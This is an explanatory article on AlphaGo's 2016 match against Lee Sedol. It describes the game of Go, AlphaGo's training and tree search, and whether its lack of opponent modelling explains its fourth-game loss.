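# AlphaGo's self-play training and its lack of opponent modelling against Lee Sedol

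## What was the 2016 match, and what question does it raise?

Google DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory in London, built AlphaGo, a computer program that plays the board game Go. In March 2016, AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional and one of the strongest players in the game's history, and won four. DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, Demis Hassabis (2026), wrote in *From games to biology and beyond* that the result had come a decade before many experts thought it possible.

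Lee won the fourth game after playing a move to which AlphaGo had given a very low probability. AlphaGo had become strong largely by playing against copies of itself, whereas a human professional prepares for a match by studying the opponent. One explanation of the loss is that AlphaGo had no model of Lee as an opponent.

### The game of Go

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid. The full-size board has 19 lines each way and 361 points. Black starts, on an empty board. Stones don't move once placed, but the opponent can capture and remove them. The British Go Association's *How to Play* explains capture in terms of liberties, which are the empty points directly beside a stone, horizontally or vertically. A stone in the middle of the board has four liberties, a stone on the side three, and a stone in the corner two. Stones of one colour on neighbouring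 points form a string and share their liberties, and the opponent captures the whole string by occupying its last liberty. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, is permanently safe. The opponent would have to fill both to capture it, and the rules forbid the first of those moves because the stone would have no liberties of its own. Much of the fighting in Go is over whether a surrounded group can make two eyes in time.

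The aim in Go is to control more of the board than the opponent. Under Chinese rules, which applied in Seoul, each player scores one point for each of their stones on the board at the end and one for each empty point those stones surround. Black moves first, an advantage worth about seven points, so White receives extra points called komi. A komi of 7.5 makes a draw impossible. When two players differ in strength, the weaker one can take Black and start with up to nine handicap stones on the board. The game ends when both players pass in succession or one resigns.

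These rules allow too many games for any computer to check them all. A chess player has about 20 possible moves at a typical moment and a Go player about 200, according to PBS's *Google artificial intelligence beats champion at world’s most complicated board game*. Looking four moves ahead therefore means examining 160,000 sequences in chess and 1.6 billion in Go. At ten moves ahead, Go has ten billion times as many sequences as chess. The shortest game in Seoul lasted 176 moves, and with 200 choices at each move, the number of possible games of that length has more than 400 digits. Different games can pass through the same positions, so there are fewer positions than games, but Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* still gives 10 to the power of 170 possible board configurations, more than the number of atoms in the known universe.

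A Go program therefore cannot use full search, which follows every line of play to its end and works back to the best move. It has to ignore most moves and judge positions long before the game ends, and it can make mistakes at either task.

### The players and the match

Before AlphaGo, the best Go programs played at the level of good amateurs. Silver and Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo*, reported that their program, running on a single machine, had won 499 of 500 games against the other leading programs. It beat them even when it gave them four free moves at the start. In October 2015, behind closed doors in London, AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the reigning European champion, 5–0. It was the first program to beat a professional in an even game on the full board.

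Fan was a 2-dan professional, however, while Lee held the top rank, 9 dan. Lee had turned professional at 12 and was known for inventive, unconventional play. Google DeepMind credits him with 18 world titles, while the Korea Herald journalist Lee Yoon-seo (2026), in *10 years ago, he beat AlphaGo*, counts 14 major international titles, presumably because the two use different lists of tournaments. Several observers expected him to win. Experts had found mistakes in AlphaGo's games against Fan, and outsiders could not tell how much the program had improved in the five months since. Lee said beforehand that he was confident. He retired from professional play in 2019. *DeepMind chief reunites with legendary Go player 10 years after historic match* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that he is now a professor at the Ulsan National Institute of Science and Technology and that Hassabis presented him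 with a plaque in April 2026.

*AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) set out the terms. The games had no handicap stones and followed Chinese rules, with a komi of 7.5 points. Each player had two hours per game, followed by three 60-second overtime periods. A player used up an overtime period only by taking more than 60 seconds over a move. The winner would receive one million US dollars, and the two sides would play all five games even if one had already won three. DeepMind gave the prize money to UNICEF, to charities for science and technology education, and to Go organisations. Aja Huang, a DeepMind team member and strong amateur, sat opposite Lee and placed the stones for AlphaGo, which ran on Google's servers in the United States.

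| Game | Date (2016) | Black | White | Winner | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 March | Lee | AlphaGo | AlphaGo | 186 |
| 2 | 10 March | AlphaGo | Lee | AlphaGo | 211 |
| 3 | 12 March | Lee | AlphaGo | AlphaGo | 176 |
| 4 | 13 March | AlphaGo | Lee | Lee | 180 |
| 5 | 15 March | Lee | AlphaGo | AlphaGo | 280 |

All five games ended by resignation. The organisers had planned to draw lots for colours in the fifth game, but Lee, who had just won with White, asked to play Black, and Hassabis agreed.

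### Self-play, opponent modelling and theory of mind

AlphaGo relies on two neural networks, which are large mathematical functions that a training procedure adjusts until their outputs become useful. The policy network gives each legal move a probability of being played, and the value network estimates who will win from a given position. During a game, AlphaGo combines them with a search through many possible continuations. The policy network limits the search to a small number of plausible moves, and the value network lets AlphaGo judge a position without playing it out to the end. As a result, AlphaGo needed much less searching than older game programs. Silver and Hassabis wrote that Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched thousands of times more positions than AlphaGo.

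Self-play is training in which a program plays against current or earlier copies of itself and learns from the results. AlphaGo's networks first learned from records of human games and then improved through self-play. The method appeals to teams that want to exceed human strength because only computing power limits the supply of games. The practice partner also improves at the same rate as the learner, but it is always the same kind of player.

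Opponent modelling means predicting how a particular opponent, or kind of opponent, will play and using the prediction to choose moves. Theory of mind, a term from psychology, means attributing beliefs, goals and intentions to another agent to explain and predict that agent's actions. People often treat the two as the same because they usually do both at once, but one is possible without the other.

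Suppose a woman plays Go every week with her neighbour. She notices that whenever she threatens one of his corners, he answers in that corner, even when a bigger move is available elsewhere, so she starts making these threats when his answer will weaken his position. Using his habits this way is opponent modelling. She doesn't need to know why he has them, and a table of his past replies would serve her just as well. One evening he puts a stone in an odd place where he has never played before, so the table can't help her. She asks herself what he is after, and sees that the stone would help a weak group of his escape three or four moves later, and that he probably hopes she still believes the group is dead. Reasoning about his aims and beliefs in this way is theory of mind. It lets her anticipate moves that have no precedent in his record, though she may be wrong, since the stone could simply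 be a blunder.

Theory of mind is thus one way of arriving at an opponent model, and a demanding one. Plain statistics about past behaviour are another.

### Did AlphaGo lose for want of a model of Lee?

Lee seems to have built up a picture of AlphaGo during the match. Hassabis collected remarks from professional commentators that week, and several described this. Yoo Changhyuk thought that Lee had tried difficult moves in the first game to unsettle the program and, when that failed, had played safe in the second. Michael Redmond suggested that Lee had departed from his true style in both games to look for a weakness. After the fourth game, Song Taegon said that Lee could now "read AlphaGo better". Lee's own comments are consistent with these spectators' impressions. The German broadcaster DW reported that, after his win, Lee told reporters he had found two weaknesses: AlphaGo had more trouble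 when it played Black, and it responded badly to an unexpected move.

The unexpected move was the 78th of the fourth game, a white stone in the centre of the board. Google DeepMind puts the chance of it being played at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo replied with a mistake and went on to lose a game that commentators had thought was going in its favour. The program had practised against itself, and it lost to a person who had been studying it, after he played a move it had rated very unlikely. AlphaGo's lack of a model of Lee may explain the defeat, but at least three other explanations would also account for it.

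One explanation is that AlphaGo searched too little. It had given move 78 a tiny probability, so it may have barely searched the positions that would follow and had no good reply ready when Lee played it. David Ormerod, who covered the match for the website Go Game Guru, suspected something like this before a full analysis was available. If he was right, more computing time or a broader search could have saved the game.

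A separate possibility is faulty evaluation, in which AlphaGo examined the right continuations but misjudged the positions they led to. Extra search is of limited help when the value network mistakes a losing position for a winning one, because the search will increasingly favour moves that lead to that position.

DeepMind attributed the loss that day to gaps in AlphaGo's training. According to a transcript in The Korea Times (2017), Silver told the press conference that because AlphaGo learns for itself it may have "holes in its knowledge", and that the team had needed a strong enough player to find them. In a statement carried by the news site beSUCCESS, he said that when a program improves through self-play, its makers have little indication of when and where the holes will occur, and cannot easily find them through internal testing alone. Hassabis told reporters much the same, and GeekWire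 quoted him as saying that DeepMind had come to Seoul to expose such weaknesses. On this account, Lee reached a kind of position that had seldom or never come up in AlphaGo's games against itself, and anyone else who reached it, human or machine, would have had the same success.

The design that Silver and Hassabis describe also has no model of the particular opponent. A program that modelled Lee might have allowed for his liking for surprising moves in bad positions, and given move 78 more attention than it would need to against an average professional. Or it might have steered earlier towards a quieter game, in which such moves seldom arise. With a theory of mind, it might also have tried to infer what Lee was preparing in the moves before.

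Several of these explanations could be true together. A gap in training can cause a faulty evaluation, and giving a move a low probability directly reduces how much AlphaGo searches it. But each explanation would have required a different change. More search, sounder evaluation or more varied training would have made AlphaGo better at Go, and so would have helped it against anyone who found the same move. A model of Lee could have helped in the fourth game without any improvement in AlphaGo's general knowledge of Go.

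## How did AlphaGo learn and choose its moves?

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui. *Nature* published the paper in January 2016, six weeks before the match against Lee in Seoul. DeepMind changed several parts of the program for that match but kept the general design, so most of the paper also applies to the version Lee played.

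DeepMind trained AlphaGo in three stages. It first trained a policy network to imitate human players, then improved a copy of that network through self-play, and finally trained a value network on games the improved copy played against itself. Plaat (2020) notes in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs, that all this training took place before a match. During a game, AlphaGo searched using networks that the opponent's moves could not change.

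### Learning to imitate human moves

The first stage of training used 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games played on the KGS Go Server, a website for playing Go. The server ranked the players between 6 and 9 dan. These are amateur ranks, and a 9-dan amateur is weaker than a 9-dan professional such as Lee. In 35.4% of the games, one player had received handicap stones.

The policy network receives each position as 48 grids of 19 by 19 numbers. One grid marks the player's own stones and another the opponent's. Others give the number of liberties each string has, how many turns ago each stone was played, and how many stones a move would capture. Two grids show the outcome of ladders, long chases in which one side keeps threatening to capture a fleeing string. None of the grids records who the opponent is. The network passes them through 13 layers, nearly all of which apply the same small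 pattern detectors, called filters, at every point of the board. The last layer gives a probability to every legal move.

Let s stand for a position, a for a move, and p(a | s) for the probability that the network gives to a in s. The network's behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights, written together as σ. For each recorded position, training changes the weights by

Δσ ∝ ∂ log p(a | s) / ∂σ

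where a is the move that the human played. Δσ is the change in the weights, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The right-hand side is the direction in which the weights must move for the logarithm of p(a | s) to rise fastest. Each step therefore makes the human's move a little more probable in that position and in others that look like it to the network. The team ran 340 million such steps over about three weeks on 50 graphics processors (GPUs). It also trained on all eight rotations and reflections of each position, since turning or mirroring the board makes no difference in Go.

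On a million positions held back for testing, the team's most accurate network predicted the human's move 57.0% of the time, while the best result from other research groups was 44.4%. AlphaGo used a less accurate network, which scored 55.4%, because it was faster. The 57.0% network had more filters and averaged its answers over all eight orientations of the board, which took about 55 milliseconds per position instead of 5. When the two networks played each other without any search, the slower one won 69% of the games. When each guided AlphaGo's search, the slower one won only 5%, because its small gain in accuracy didn't make up for the reduced search.

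The team also trained a much cruder predictor, the rollout policy, on 8 million positions from another server, Tygem. It uses only small patterns of stones around the last move and around each candidate move, and it predicted the human's move 24.2% of the time. But it takes only 2 microseconds to choose a move, compared with 3 milliseconds for a policy network, so AlphaGo could use it to play games to the end during a search.

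### Improving through self-play

A network that imitates people also imitates their mistakes, so the second stage changed the goal from predicting human moves to winning. The team copied the imitation network, with the copy's weights written ρ, and had the copy play 10,000 batches of 128 games, about 1.3 million in all. This took one day on 50 GPUs.

Each game ended with a result z, which was +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. The team then went back through the game and, for every move, changed the weights by

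Δρ ∝ z · ∂ log p(a | s) / ∂ρ

This is the first rule multiplied by the result. If the player who made move a went on to win, the update makes a more probable in that position. If that player lost, the sign reverses and a becomes less probable. The rule can't identify which moves decided the game, so it reinforces a blunder in a won game just as it does a brilliant move. Training works anyway because good moves occur more often in wins than in losses, and over a million games the difference adds up. When the team ran the training a second time, it replaced z with z − v(s), where v(s) is the value network's estimate of the result from position s. A win from a position that was already winning then changes the weights very little. Subtracting v(s) made the trained network slightly stronger.

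In each game, the network played a version of itself chosen at random from a pool. The pool began with the imitation network, and the team added the current version after every 500 batches. Silver and colleagues explained that the pool made training more stable by preventing overfitting to the current policy. Overfitting means learning peculiarities of the training material that don't hold elsewhere. A network that played only its latest copy could improve its results by exploiting a passing weakness of that copy, and could forget how to beat a style of play it had abandoned. With a pool, it had to keep beating its older versions too. Variety was still limited, because the pool grew to only about 20 versions, all descended from the same imitation network and separated by at most a day of training.

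The self-play network won more than 80% of its games against the imitation network. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, which was then the strongest open-source Go program and ranked 2-dan amateur on KGS. The self-play network did no search, while Pachi ran 100,000 simulations before each move. The best earlier network of this kind, trained only on human games, had won 11% of its games against Pachi.

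### Learning to judge positions

Go programs before AlphaGo had no good way to judge a position directly. In *Mastering the Game of Go*, a lecture at the University of Alberta shortly before the fifth game in Seoul, Müller recalled that researchers had found learned knowledge useful for choosing moves but had considered it hopeless for evaluating positions. The strongest programs instead played the game out from the position many times with fast, partly random moves and counted how often each side won.

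AlphaGo's value network estimates the average result when the self-play network plays both sides from a given position to the end. The DeepMind team chose this target because they could measure it, whereas nobody can calculate the ideal target for Go, the result under perfect play by both sides. The value network has almost the same structure as the policy network, but it outputs a single number, v(s), between −1 for a certain loss and +1 for a certain win, with 0 meaning an even game. Adding 1 and dividing by 2 converts this value to a win rate, so 0.6 corresponds to an 80% chance of winning.

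Writing θ for this network's weights, each training step changes them by

Δθ ∝ (z − v(s)) · ∂v(s) / ∂θ

which moves the estimate towards the actual result z, and moves it further when the error is larger.

The team first trained the value network on the KGS games, and it overfitted badly. A game of 200 moves supplies 200 positions, but each differs from the one before by a single stone and they all share the same final result. The network can therefore reduce its error by memorising who won each game, which does not help it evaluate new games. The mean squared error, the average of (z − v(s))², was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on positions from games the network had not seen.

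To keep the network from memorising its training material, the team generated over 30 million new games and took only one position from each. The network's error was then 0.226 on the training positions, which was higher than before, and 0.234 on new positions, which was much lower than before.

For each of these games, the team picked a random move number U between 1 and 450. The imitation network played the first U − 1 moves, and the team picked the next move completely at random from the legal moves. The self-play network then played both sides until the end. The team kept the position just after the random move and the final result. The random move made the positions more varied, since it often led to situations that neither network would have reached on its own. But the self-play network played all the moves that followed, so the recorded result depended on the moves it found. If a position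 contained a winning move that the self-play network almost never played, the value network would usually learn to rate the position as lost.

The finished value network consistently predicted the results of human expert games more accurately than fast rollouts did. It was nearly as accurate as playing the position out repeatedly with the full self-play network, and it used 15,000 times less computation.

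### How the search chose a move

AlphaGo's Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of possible continuations. The current position is the root, and each branch is a move that leads to a new position. The search runs as many simulations as time allows. Each simulation follows a path from the root to the edge of the tree, evaluates the position there, and updates the statistics of every move on the path.

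**Selection.** At each position s on the way down, the search takes the move a with the highest total of Q(s, a) + u(s, a), where

u(s, a) = c · P(s, a) · √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

The symbols have the following meanings:

- Q(s, a) is the average value of all simulations so far that passed through move a, on the same scale from −1 to +1.
- u(s, a) is an exploration bonus, which favours moves that the search has tried less often.
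- P(s, a) is the prior, the probability that the policy network gave to the move before any search.
- N(s, a) is the number of visits, meaning how many simulations have taken move a from position s.
- Σ N(s, b) is the sum of the visits to all moves b available in s, and so counts the simulations that have gone on from s.
- c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. AlphaGo used 5.

As an invented example, say 100 simulations have continued from a position with three plausible moves. The square root of 100 is 10, so each move's bonus is 50 × P / (1 + N).

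| Move | Prior P | Visits N | Average value Q | Bonus u | Q + u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 80 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| B | 0.1 | 20 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| C | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The next simulation takes move A, even though B has the better average so far. Each visit to A shrinks its bonus, and if the averages stay the same, B overtakes A after seven more visits to A. With enough simulations, both bonuses become small, and the search mostly chooses the move with the better average.

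The search takes much longer to try move C. C's bonus grows only with the square root of the total visits, and if the averages of A and B don't change, the search first tries C after about 1,500 simulations. With a prior of 0.0001 instead of 0.001, this would take more than 90,000 simulations. A low prior can thus delay a move's first simulation beyond the time available, although it doesn't rule the move out. If C turns out to be excellent when the search tries it, its average value rises and the search soon returns to it.

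The same formula chooses moves for both players in the tree, each from that player's own point of view.

Once the search had visited a move about 40 times, it added the resulting position to the tree, a step called **expansion**. AlphaGo adjusted this threshold during play to match the speed of its GPUs. The policy network ran once on each new position to supply the priors for the moves available there. Before expansion, the search didn't compare different replies to the move.

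**Evaluation.** When a simulation reaches a position at the edge of the tree, called a leaf, AlphaGo evaluates it in two ways. The value network gives its estimate v. The rollout policy also plays both sides from the leaf to the end of the game, which gives a result z of +1 or −1. AlphaGo combines the two as

V = (1 − λ) · v + λ · z

where λ sets the weight of the rollout. AlphaGo used 0.5, which counts both equally.

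To test this mixture, Silver and colleagues held a tournament between variants of the program and rated them on the Elo scale, where a player rated 230 points above another should win about 79% of their games. The variant with both kinds of evaluation reached 2,890, compared with 2,416 for rollouts alone and 2,177 for the value network alone. A policy network that played the move it rated most probable, without any search, reached only 1,517. The team thought that the two evaluations complemented each other because the value network gives a fallible estimate of the outcome between strong players, while a rollout gives the exact score of a game between weak ones.

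**Backing up.** AlphaGo then goes back along the path that the simulation took. It adds one to N for each move on the path and recalculates Q as the average of V over all simulations that passed through that move:

Q(s, a) = (1 / N(s, a)) · Σ V

Later simulations concentrate on the better replies, so this average increasingly reflects strong play by both sides, at least among the moves the search has examined.

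When its time was up, AlphaGo played the most visited move at the root of its search tree. Visit counts are more reliable than average values, because a few lucky rollouts can give a rarely visited move a high average, but a move collects many visits only if its average holds up as the search continues. If the most visited move did not also have the highest average, AlphaGo searched for longer. It also continued searching during the opponent's turn, and it kept the part of the tree that followed from the moves played. It resigned when its best move had a value below −0.8, which is equivalent to a win rate of 10%.

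The tree also contains the replies that AlphaGo predicts. In one informal game, Fan Hui answered a move differently from the main line of AlphaGo's search. In his commentary afterwards, Fan said he preferred the reply AlphaGo had predicted.

More computing power made AlphaGo stronger, but each addition helped less. A single machine with 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs lost 77% of its games to a distributed version with 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. Expanding the distributed version to 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs raised its rating by only 28 points. This counts somewhat against the idea that more search alone would have won AlphaGo the fourth game, although an average over many games can hide a large benefit in a few unusual positions.

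### Why the search used human priors

The team had two policy networks that could supply the priors. The self-play network was clearly the better player, but AlphaGo played better with priors from the imitation network. Silver and colleagues suggested that this was "presumably because humans select a diverse beam of promising moves", while self-play training optimises for the single best move.

The selection formula makes this explanation plausible. If a network puts nearly all its probability on one move, the other moves get tiny bonuses and the search has few chances to find a better one. A network that spreads its probability over five reasonable moves plays worse on its own, but it gives the search five moves to compare. The explanation is still a guess, hence the word "presumably", and Plaat writes that researchers don't yet fully understand why the weaker network worked better. They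 could test the explanation by evening out the self-play network's probabilities and checking whether it then guided the search as well as the imitation network did.

Plaat also points out that AlphaGo's exploration constant of 5 was high for a Go program, since most earlier programs used values below 0.75. Because the constant multiplies the prior, a high value mainly helps moves to which the network already gives a reasonable probability, so it doesn't necessarily mean that AlphaGo searched unusually widely. In the example above, doubling c would raise C's bonus from 0.05 to 0.1, and A's from 0.31 to 0.62.

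The self-play network was the stronger player, but AlphaGo played better when the imitation network suggested moves. The value network, however, made AlphaGo stronger when it had learned from the self-play network's games rather than the imitation network's.

Self-play therefore influenced AlphaGo's games more narrowly than descriptions of the program often suggest. The rollout policy and the network that supplied the priors had both learned only from human games. Self-play affected AlphaGo's choice of moves through the value network, which supplied half of each evaluation.

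### The version that played Lee

The program that beat Fan Hui in a formal five-game match also played him in five informal games with less time per move, and lost two of them. DeepMind then had five months to improve the program before the match with Lee, and did not publish the changes in that time. In his lecture, Müller could say only that the new version had done much more self-play and ran on similar hardware.

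*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017), a paper on the later program AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, gives details of two earlier versions. It calls them AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee and describes them as similar in most respects. The most important difference it lists is in how the value network was trained. AlphaGo Fan's value network learned from games in which the self-play network moved without searching. AlphaGo Lee's learned from fast games that the whole program, including its search, played against itself. The team repeated this process several times, so that a better value network made the program stronger, and the stronger program produced better games for training the next value network.

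This changed what the value network estimated. In AlphaGo Fan, it estimated who would win if two players finished the game without looking ahead. Such players miss many tactical sequences that a search would find, so their results are misleading for positions that depend on those sequences. In AlphaGo Lee, the training results came from players that did look ahead, though only briefly. But these players were still copies of AlphaGo, so a move that AlphaGo's search tended to overlook would have been rare in the new games too.

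*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) reports that AlphaGo learned from at least 100 million games, with 30 million used in each round of training. These figures come from personal communication with David Silver, who led the AlphaGo research. Lake and colleagues estimate that Lee had played about 50,000 games in his life, so AlphaGo learned from at least 2,000 times as many.

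The team also enlarged both networks from 192 to 256 filters per layer and trained them for longer. It replaced the 176 GPUs with 48 tensor processing units, chips Google had designed for neural networks, which let the program evaluate positions faster during a search.

In the tournament that Silver and colleagues ran for the 2017 paper, AlphaGo Fan was rated 3,144 and AlphaGo Lee 3,739. The 595-point gap means AlphaGo Lee should win about 97% of games between them. The ratings don't show how much each change contributed. They also come from a tournament between programs, most of them versions of AlphaGo, and a new version can beat its predecessors easily while keeping a weakness that none of them can exploit.

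The 2017 paper mentions no change in the source of the priors. If AlphaGo Lee still took its priors from a network that imitated players on KGS, then the 1 in 10,000 probability it gave Lee's 78th move was an estimate of how often a strong amateur would play there. Self-play would not have affected that number, although it did affect how AlphaGo judged the positions that followed the move.

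## What did AlphaGo assume about its opponent?

A program that looks ahead in a two-player game needs a rule for choosing the other player's moves, and that rule works as a prediction of the opponent. AlphaGo therefore had an implicit opponent model, which came from its search and training and was the same for everyone it played. It had no explicit model, since no part of the program stored anything about Lee or could learn about him during a game.

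### The opponent inside the search

AlphaGo's search used the same formula and policy network to pick moves for both players. Silver and colleagues explain that the network's input grids labelled each stone "player" or "opponent" rather than black or white, with "player" meaning whoever was about to move. When the search reached a position where it was Lee's turn, the program labelled his stones "player" and AlphaGo's "opponent". The network therefore gave the same output for identically labelled positions, whether the move was for AlphaGo or for Lee. The value network received one extra grid, which recorded whether the player to move was Black, presumably because komi makes the two colours unequal.

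To evaluate an attack on one of Lee's groups, AlphaGo has to predict his reply. The policy network might give 60% to the reply that most strong amateurs would choose, 30% to a safer one, and 0.01% to an odd sacrifice. Early simulations mostly follow the 60% reply, but as the visits add up, the search shifts towards whichever reply has the best average result for Lee. AlphaGo therefore predicts at first that Lee will play like a typical strong amateur and, after enough simulations, that he will choose the move AlphaGo itself rates best for him. In the University of Toronto's *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match*, Chris Maddison, who worked on AlphaGo as a doctoral student, said that human-like preferences guide the search at first, but AlphaGo can override them if it discovers better moves.

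The shift away from amateur play takes many simulations, and positions far down the tree get few. Eight or ten moves ahead, the moves the search assigned to Lee were still close to an amateur's. Beyond the edge of the tree, the two evaluation methods relied on further assumptions about how he would play.

| Part of the calculation | How it filled in Lee's moves |
|---|---|
| Replies with few visits | Moves that 6- to 9-dan amateurs on KGS would probably play |
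| Replies with many visits | Moves with the best results for Lee, by AlphaGo's evaluation |
| Value network | Moves that a copy of AlphaGo played in training |
| Rollouts | Very fast moves based on small local patterns |

These assumptions affect what AlphaGo's win rate means. *Renewal*, Fan's commentary on the fifth game, reports a win rate of 76% after 80 moves. This was roughly AlphaGo's chance of winning if two equally strong programs played on from that position, not an estimate of its chance of beating Lee. AlphaGo also used its win rate to decide when to resign. A position from which it would beat a copy of itself only 10% of the time might still offer better odds against a person who is tired or short of time.

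### What AlphaGo could know about Lee

None of the networks' inputs recorded the opponent's name, rank, earlier games or remaining time. Eight input grids showed how recently each stone was played, which was the closest thing to a record of behaviour. From these, the policy network could learn that KGS players in general often answer a threat close to where it was made, but not whether a particular opponent did.

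After each of Lee's moves, AlphaGo continued searching from the new position. Its priors for his next move were the same as for any player who had reached that position through the same last few moves. A person who saw a move they had given a 1 in 10,000 chance might decide they had misjudged the opponent and look for more surprises, but AlphaGo had no equivalent step.

AlphaGo did not adapt its play to Lee, although some descriptions of the match suggest that it did. The morning after the first game, Hassabis told the Verge journalist Sam Byford, in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on how AI will shape the future*, that AlphaGo had "played Lee Se-dol at his own game", which was creative fighting. But by Hassabis's account, Lee had started fights across the whole board. AlphaGo only had to find good moves in the resulting positions, and it would have looked for the same moves against any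 opponent. In the same interview, Hassabis recalled working on *Theme Park*, a video game whose AI, unlike AlphaGo, adapted to the way each person played.

Lake and colleagues point out that a child watching an expert play an unfamiliar video game can infer that the character on the screen is seeking rewards and avoiding punishment, which helps the child learn which objects are good and which are bad. AlphaGo lacked this kind of inference. It didn't have to infer Lee's goal, because its search assumes that both players want to win. The search also uses one evaluation for both players, so it can't represent Lee as believing something false about the position.

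Fan describes a moment in the fifth game when this might have mattered. After 68 moves, AlphaGo's win rate was above 70%, but Lee seemed pleased with his position because he had just captured some stones on the left. At move 79 he had to choose between extending a threatened group into the centre and retreating to make an eye. AlphaGo rated the extension as better. Fan thought Lee, given his style, would have extended in perhaps nine games out of ten from that position. Lee retreated, and Fan thought this was mainly because Lee felt he was ahead.

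A model of Lee's style would have made the wrong prediction, as would AlphaGo's evaluation. Predicting the retreat would have required estimating what Lee believed about the score. But Fan offered his explanation after seeing the move, so nobody can check whether he would have predicted it.

Fan also thought that AlphaGo's constant, unfeeling rhythm could unnerve its opponents. According to the Asia Business Daily's *It Felt Like Playing Tennis Against a Wall*, Lee recalled in 2024 that AlphaGo had no "game rhythm". AlphaGo may have been harder to play against because it did not respond to Lee as a person, although neither man tried to separate this effect from that of AlphaGo's strength.

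### Whether DeepMind prepared AlphaGo for Lee

DeepMind did not train AlphaGo specifically to play Lee. The human games in the published training data came from amateurs on internet servers, and the rest of the training was self-play. Even if Lee had played some of the server games under a pseudonym, no input to the networks would have distinguished his moves from other players'. AlphaGo also had no opening book (a stored list of prepared opening moves), where plans for a particular opponent would naturally have gone.

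A policy network that imitated Lee would have been hard to train. Lee has played an estimated 50,000 games. With about 100 of his own moves in each, they would supply about 5 million positions, roughly a sixth as many as the KGS collection. Presumably nobody recorded most of those games. The team could have adjusted the existing network towards his style with fewer examples, but it would still have had to check that the result predicted Lee better than it predicted other professionals.

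An opponent model built from old games can also go out of date. Maddison told the University of Toronto that professionals who had studied AlphaGo's October games gave it only a 5 to 10% chance of winning each game against Lee, but DeepMind had since replaced that version. Lee could change too, and after the first game Hassabis expected him to come back with a different strategy that same day.

AlphaGo almost certainly stayed the same for all five games. The published method has no step that changes the networks during play. DeepMind could in principle have retrained them between games, but would have gained little. Training the original value network took a week on 50 GPUs and used 50 million batches of 32 positions. The first four games against Lee had 753 moves in total, enough for only 23 batches.

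Later statements by the team also fit this conclusion. Maddison said after the match that the researchers would spend the following weeks studying the games for possible improvements. Andy Okun, reporting on Silver's 2017 talk in Wuzhen, China, treats the program that defeated Lee as a single version, AlphaGo Lee. So Lee, unlike AlphaGo, could use what he learned in one game in the next.

### Why a perfect player needs no opponent model

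There is a good theoretical argument for ignoring who the opponent is. Go is a zero-sum game, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. It is also a game of perfect information. Both players can see the whole position, so neither has to infer anything hidden from the other's moves, as poker players do when they use an opponent's betting to guess their cards.

For such games, Silver and colleagues define an optimal value v*(s), the result that the player to move in position s will get if both sides play perfectly from there. If the game is over, v*(s) is simply the final result. Otherwise,

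v*(s) = max [ −v*(s′) ]

where s′ stands for each position that a legal move can lead to, and max means taking the largest of these values. The minus sign is there because it is the opponent's turn in s′, and a good result for the opponent is a bad one for the player who has just moved. Starting from finished games and working backwards, this rule would give every position in Go a value, if anyone had enough computing power to apply it.

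**Minimax play** means always choosing a move whose result is best if the opponent replies as well as possible.

If a position is worth +1 to Black, who is to move, then by the rule Black has at least one move that leaves White in a position worth −1 to White. Every reply White can make then leads to another position worth +1 to Black, because otherwise White's position would be worth more than −1. Black can keep finding such moves until the game ends in a win. This holds however White chooses its moves, whether White is a champion, a beginner or a program built to beat Black. A perfect player in a winning position therefore has no use for an opponent model, because it is already certain to win.

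Imperfect players don't have this protection. Let u(A, B) be the average result for strategy A when it plays strategy B. A **best response** to B is whichever strategy A makes u(A, B) as large as possible. The **exploitability** of B is the amount by which this result exceeds what the challenger would get if both sides played perfectly:

exploitability of B = u(best response to B, B) − result under perfect play

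Perfect play has an exploitability of zero. Otherwise, a strategy's exploitability depends on its worst weakness, whereas its rating depends on its average results against the opponents it has played. Suppose a program beats professionals in 999 games out of 1,000 but always makes the same losing mistake in one unusual kind of position. If a challenger can steer every game into such a position, the best response to the program wins every time and scores +1. If perfect play by the program would have held the challenger to −1, its exploitability is 2, the highest possible value.

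AlphaGo was less predictable than this imaginary program. It rotated or reflected the board at random before each network evaluation and ran many searches in parallel, so it could play different moves in the same position. That made it harder to beat by repeating an earlier game, but didn't correct any mistakes in its judgement.

### Where the argument stops

Perfect play guarantees only the theoretical result, which may be a loss. Komi rules out draws, so one colour must win if both sides play perfectly, but nobody has proved which. Fan mentions that AlphaGo preferred White. If White is the winning colour, even a perfect player in AlphaGo's place would have started its two games as Black in Seoul, including the fourth, in a lost position. It could have won them only if Lee made a mistake.

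In a lost position every legal move has the value −1, so minimax does not distinguish between them, but some are much harder for a person to answer. Suppose that Black is in a lost position with two possible moves, A and B, and that White's next reply settles the game. White has one correct reply to each move. The correct reply to A is an obvious capture, which this White player finds 95% of the time. The correct reply to B is a quiet move on the other side of the board, which the player finds only 40% of the time.

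| Black's move | Result after the correct reply | Result after any other reply | Minimax value | Average result against this player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0.95 × (−1) + 0.05 × (+1) = −0.90 |
| B | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0.40 × (−1) + 0.60 × (+1) = +0.20 |

Both moves lose against perfect play, so minimax treats them as equal, but A gives Black a 5% chance of winning and B gives 60%. Choosing B also adds no risk, because if White is better than expected and finds the quiet move, Black is no worse off than after A.

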